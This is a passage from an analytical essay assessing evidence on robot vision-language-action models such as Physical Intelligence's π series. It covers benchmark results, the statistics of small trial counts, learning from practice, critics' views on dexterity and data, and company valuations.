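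Scores on LIBERO-Plus have also risen quickly. The benchmark has 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), its standard rules have models train only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. π0's seven scores in the table average 56%. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world action model, about two points above the score it reports for π0.5.

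The extreme brittleness of 2025 was therefore not inherent to VLAs, but changes of viewpoint remain difficult. The ΔWAM model succeeds only 60.9% of the time when the camera moves. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 scores 80% overall but 66% with a moved camera and 61% with a different starting pose.

### How much ten trials can show

Tests on real robots avoid the artificiality of simulation, but they are slow, so developers often run few of them. The π0 and π0.5 teams typically made ten attempts per task. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10. A standard way to estimate the range of plausible true success rates is the 95% Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96:

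(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this becomes:

(0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384 = 0.49 to 0.94

A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials might really succeed about half the time, or almost always. A rival that succeeds in 5 of 10 has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%, so ten trials each cannot reliably show which is better. With 80 successes in 100, the first robot's interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. The calculation assumes that the trials are typical of the conditions the robot will meet. If every trial takes place in one tidy laboratory, running more of them won't show how the robot performs in a cluttered kitchen.

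Larger tests can still leave close results undecided. Lu and colleagues tested their own model and π0.5 in 200 real-robot trials each. Their model succeeded 68% of the time, 5.5 percentage points more than π0.5, but the margin of error on that difference is about nine points.

### Blind tests outside the company

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce developers' influence on the results. Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, chose their own scenes and tasks. A central server assigned them two models without revealing which they were. The evaluators ran both under nearly identical conditions, scored each one's progress and recorded which they preferred.

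The team combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven models. They also ranked the models by running every model on every task, and the combined ranking matched that one more closely than conventional testing at a single site did. RoboArena is not fully independent of Physical Intelligence, since Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine co-wrote both it and the π papers. Hiding the models' names limits how much this overlap could affect the results. But a ranking shows only which models are better than others, and even the best may fail most of the time.

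The strongest outside evidence on π0.5 comes from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five VLAs, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and three general-purpose AI models that controlled the robots as agents. The tests ran in September and October 2026. To measure performance close to the training data, the team recorded 100 demonstrations of each task at the test site, trained the VLAs on them, and ran 25 trials per task. Averaged over five tasks per robot, π0.5 succeeded 77.6% of the time on a low-cost arm, 84% on a Franka research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. None of the VLAs completed any task on a humanoid.

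In the other part, the models had no training on the specific tasks. Evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, made up tasks with whatever was at hand and ran 5,699 blind comparisons. The team sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing or handling cloth, and no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category.

The contrast supports the critics' main criticism, but it overstates the effect of novelty, because the evaluators' tasks were probably harder on average as well as new. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, since success was only 30.7% even on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 on a ten-point difficulty scale. On tasks rated 9 or 10, it was 0.4%.

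In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose models got further with the task than the VLAs in 394, the VLAs got further in 265, and the rest were tied. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the low-cost arm and the two-armed robot. These results fit Hausman's argument that robots improve as outside models improve, but they also suggest that turning such a model into a VLA may not always be necessary.

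RoboColosseum may itself be biased. At least three of its authors also built MolmoAct2, which scored highest among the VLAs in all six categories of unfamiliar tasks. The evaluators did not know which model they were running, but the VLAs had learned to control two of the robots from MolmoAct2's datasets, which may have favoured that model. The models' ranking also varied considerably between robots, and a model's rank before training on specific tasks was a poor predictor of its rank afterwards, so there may be no single best VLA.

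Nguyen and colleagues did not test π0.7. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of robot and task, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. Even the lower range is far above the 13% maximum in RoboColosseum, but Physical Intelligence chose the tasks for its own model. A better model and easier tests may each explain part of the gap, and only a blind trial of π0.7 on tasks chosen by outsiders would show how much.

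## Can data and practice make the robots reliable, and do the claims match the results?

π0.7 succeeds more than 90% of the time on many familiar tasks, which is high for a research robot. But a robot with a 90% success rate still fails one time in ten, so someone has to stay nearby to help it.

### How small errors add up

Long jobs are harder than short ones. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the robot completes each step 99% of the time. If a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is:

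0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So almost one job in five fails. If the robot detects and corrects half of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises to 99.5% and its chance of finishing the job rises to 90%. If it can retry every failed step once with the same odds of success, its chance of finishing is 99.8%.

This calculation assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which is optimistic for imitation learning. The recordings mostly show competent people, who rarely drop the shirt or miss the handle. A small error can therefore put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from anything it has learned. Roboticists call this compounding errors.

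Adding mistakes and recoveries to the training data helps, as the π0 team had argued. But *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes another limit of imitation, which is that a policy that copies people can at best perform as well as the demonstrations.

### Learning from practice

π∗0.6 is a Physical Intelligence model from November 2025, and Hausman is one of its authors. Its training method, Recap, adds practice to imitation. The robot first learns a task from demonstrations and then attempts it many times. In some attempts an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

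A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. It treats failure as a very large number of steps. If V is minus the number of steps remaining, the program can judge any run of N steps by its "advantage":

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function estimates that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it estimates 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot fumbles and the second estimate is 120 instead, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30.

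The program labels each training example "Advantage: positive" if the value exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It always labels human corrections positive. As with π0.7's quality labels, the model trains on both good and bad attempts, then is prompted to produce good ones when the robot is working.

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and for the harder laundry test, which used button-up shirts. It also roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the button-up shirts.

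The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised throughput by 50%. Boxes took 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice the starting level after the second.

The team also tried to fix a specific fault in an earlier version of the model, which often folded a T-shirt collar down when the shirt started in a certain position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can fix a known mistake, though the test used one shirt and one starting position.

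Amin and colleagues describe the result as "practically useful levels of robustness", and report that one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. A 90% success rate is more useful when failures do little harm. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, which is usually less serious than breaking something. The process still relied on people to judge attempts, intervene and reset the scene. The team trained the model separately for each task, so the results don't show that practising one job makes the robot more reliable at others.

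Robots built for a single job can be more reliable. In DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026), the French startup Gobano Robotics reports a 99.5% success rate for a robot that folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. The robot's throughput was 68% of a human worker's. Gobano attributes much of the system's value to its ability to detect and correct its own mistakes. White towels are much easier to fold than button-up shirts, but the 99.5% figure gives an idea of the reliability a commercial laundry might expect.

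### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Practice helps less when a robot's sensors don't detect what went wrong. Rodney Brooks, who led a humanoid research group at MIT and has founded several robot companies, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this is the main problem with today's humanoids. He accepts that learning from large datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that each success depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

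Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, which shows how much touch contributes to speed and skill. But she still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand.

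Brooks names Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids largely on videos of people. His criticism also applies to teleoperation, because the operator feels little or no force from the robot. It therefore covers much of the data behind π0 and its successors, though his target is humanoids, not VLAs as such. He expects profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

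π∗0.6 is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Its inputs were three camera images and the positions of the joints and grippers, with no touch sensors, yet it could pack ground coffee and lock the filter holder into an espresso machine. Some jobs that require force evidently don't require a sense of touch.

Still, people who build these robots accept part of Brooks's point. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, acknowledged that VLAs basically learn to move between specified poses. She was surprised by how well this works, but thought that even an internet-sized amount of such data would very likely not be enough. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said that videos and demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently.

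MIT's Pulkit Agrawal explained that robots can often get around the problem by moving slowly. A slow robot can place its gripper precisely, so it has less need to control force, but it also gets less done per hour.

Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that the VLA architecture is "just all wrong" and "doomed to fail". He wants models that learn about force and acceleration from the start. His verdict seems too strong for tasks such as folding laundry, where VLAs already work fairly well. Engineers could also add force readings to a VLA's inputs, but, as Brooks points out, they would first have to collect the data.

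### The 100,000-year data gap

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg is more concerned with the amount of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large VLM. He credits the figure to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, the first author of the π0 paper. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years.

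The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, roughly the same as π0's 10,000 hours (1.1 years). Many robots working together had collected a dataset of that size in just under a year. He calculates that at the same rate, collecting as much data as a chatbot is trained on would take 100,000 years.

The rate of data collection is unlikely to stay the same. By November 2025, Amin and colleagues were training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, or at least two years' worth. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would grow from one year of data to 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. The comparison also assumes that robots need as much robot data as chatbots need text, but training on web data reduces the amount they need. No one knows how much robot data would be enough.

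Goldberg expects data and learning to produce general-purpose robots eventually, so his disagreement is about timing. He doubts that simulation or online video will close the gap quickly. Simulators get the small forces between a gripper and an object wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but the problem of extracting precise 3D hand movements from it is still unsolved. Physical Intelligence seems more optimistic about video. In December 2025 it published work on how its models, as they get larger, begin to transfer skills from videos of people to robots.

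Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, putting robots to work now, and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than π0's dataset, but it comes from a narrow job. The machines also still drop a package a few times an hour and need human help.

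His criticism applies to VLAs, because he objects to relying only on models that learn everything from data. It also applies to humanoids. The Robot Report presents his argument as a response to predictions by Elon Musk and NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang that humanoids will soon work in factories and homes.

### Is more data the wrong goal?

Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Digit, goes further than Goldberg. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he considers it fundamentally flawed to assume that more training data is the answer. *Media Monitor* was summarizing "AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon", which MIT Technology Review published in October 2026. That article is about humanoids, but it also covers the VLAs that control the most advanced robots, so his objection applies to both.

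In March, Hurst had described to Quanta Magazine another way for robots to handle force. Engineers choose motors that come close to regulating force by themselves, then let a neural network practise in simulation a million times before it controls the real robot. This approach relies more on hardware and practice than on demonstrations.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Hurst's claim. More varied data clearly helped π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, so collecting data is not pointless. But Recap's gains came from several hundred to about two thousand attempts per task, a small addition to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Learning from the robot's own mistakes seems to improve reliability more than another large batch of demonstrations would.

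### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

Hausman told Sequoia Capital that robotics has always been "bottlenecked on intelligence", and that robots have long been capable of incredible things in homes and factories. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who works on models related to VLAs, made a similar argument to Quanta Magazine. He said that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it, so roboticists who blame it are making excuses.

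Benjie Holson, one of Brooks's colleagues, offered a partial test by proposing 15 household tasks that he considered difficult for humanoids. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he explains that spraying window cleaner takes a strong finger that can move independently, and that spreading peanut butter takes a firm grip on the knife. The hardest tasks included using a key and hanging up a dress shirt.

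Holson expected the tasks to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. The company used a version of π0.6 that it had trained further for the challenge. The results are better evidence than a demonstration the company designed because, as Physical Intelligence points out, it did not choose the tasks.

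The result shows that current hardware can do more than Holson expected, which supports Hausman, although four of the tasks remained undone. It provides less evidence about reliability, because a robot that completes a task once may not be able to do it every time. It also doesn't resolve Brooks's complaint that robots learn individual tasks without becoming dexterous in general.

Hausman's "always" is also too strong. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that researchers had tried reinforcement learning on walking robots before, but conventional motors broke when the robot made mistakes. More flexible motors, which Kim pioneered, made this training possible. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Intelligence is probably the main bottleneck for tasks that a person can do well by teleoperating the robot, such as folding shirts. If even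 a skilled operator struggles with a task, the robot may need better hands or sensors.

### What videos and deployments show

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows only that it folded that shirt once. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, that the scene may be set up to avoid difficulties, and that editing may make the robot look faster or more reliable. Even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

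Some videos also hide that a person is controlling the robot. The home robot Neo, made by 1X, costs $20,000 and still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to *Media Monitor*. DeGeurin says the operator wears a virtual-reality headset.

Physical Intelligence avoids some of these problems. The π∗0.6 paper reports success rates alongside its videos, which include time lapses of robots working for hours. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) states the playback speed of its clips. In that announcement, from October 13, the company opened a test version of an API that lets other companies train the latest models on their own data and run them on their robots.

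One clip, played at double speed, shows a wheel loader from a company called Actor, with nobody inside, filling a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. Another shows a robot from Almond smoothing the edges of parts used to build the same type of robot. Almond's team had worked with the API for four days.

The company wanted to know whether its models work across many industries and machines, and how easily developers can improve them. The examples are reasonable evidence on both points. A customer would also need to know how often the robot needs help over weeks of work and whether it costs less than the alternatives, and can't learn that from a clip or a short development time. Most of the applications ran the model over the internet, and some had connection problems.

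In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) had compared its goal to the way app developers can simply call an existing language model. The API is a step in that direction and saves developers a lot of engineering. But they still have to teach the robot their particular job, which means collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it and using the failures to decide what to record next.

### Research before revenue

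In late October 2026, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). The report relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said the company had no revenue and that the API had increased investors' interest. The company had raised money earlier in the year at a valuation of $11.5 billion.

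When Sequoia Capital asked Hausman why his company builds models instead of a complete robot product, he answered with his view of the bottleneck. The case for waiting follows from that view, because if every application lacks the same piece, it makes sense to build that piece once. The API announcement similarly argues that construction, surgery and warehouse work each require an entire company, and that none of those companies should have to solve physical intelligence from scratch.

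This is a coherent strategy, but the valuation reflects investors' expectations and isn't evidence that the robots work. Goldberg doubts that investors will wait very long. Skild AI, a rival of Physical Intelligence that also builds general software for robots, said in September that its annual revenue had passed $100 million. Investors had valued Skild at $14 billion in January. So a company can apparently earn revenue while developing general models, though revenue alone doesn't show whose models are better.

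The boldest forecasts come from people selling humanoids or the chips for them. Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue, and that public sales could begin by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Huang claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year. With less than a month of 2026 left, none of the test results are close to that level, and the VLAs' humanoid results in RoboColosseum are the furthest from it. Hurst, who also sells humanoids, expects it to be another ten years before they do useful work in homes.

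Unlike Musk's and Huang's forecasts, Hausman's claims about the bottleneck and about what models can learn from robot data do not depend on a humanoid body or come with a deadline. That makes them more plausible, but also harder to prove wrong.
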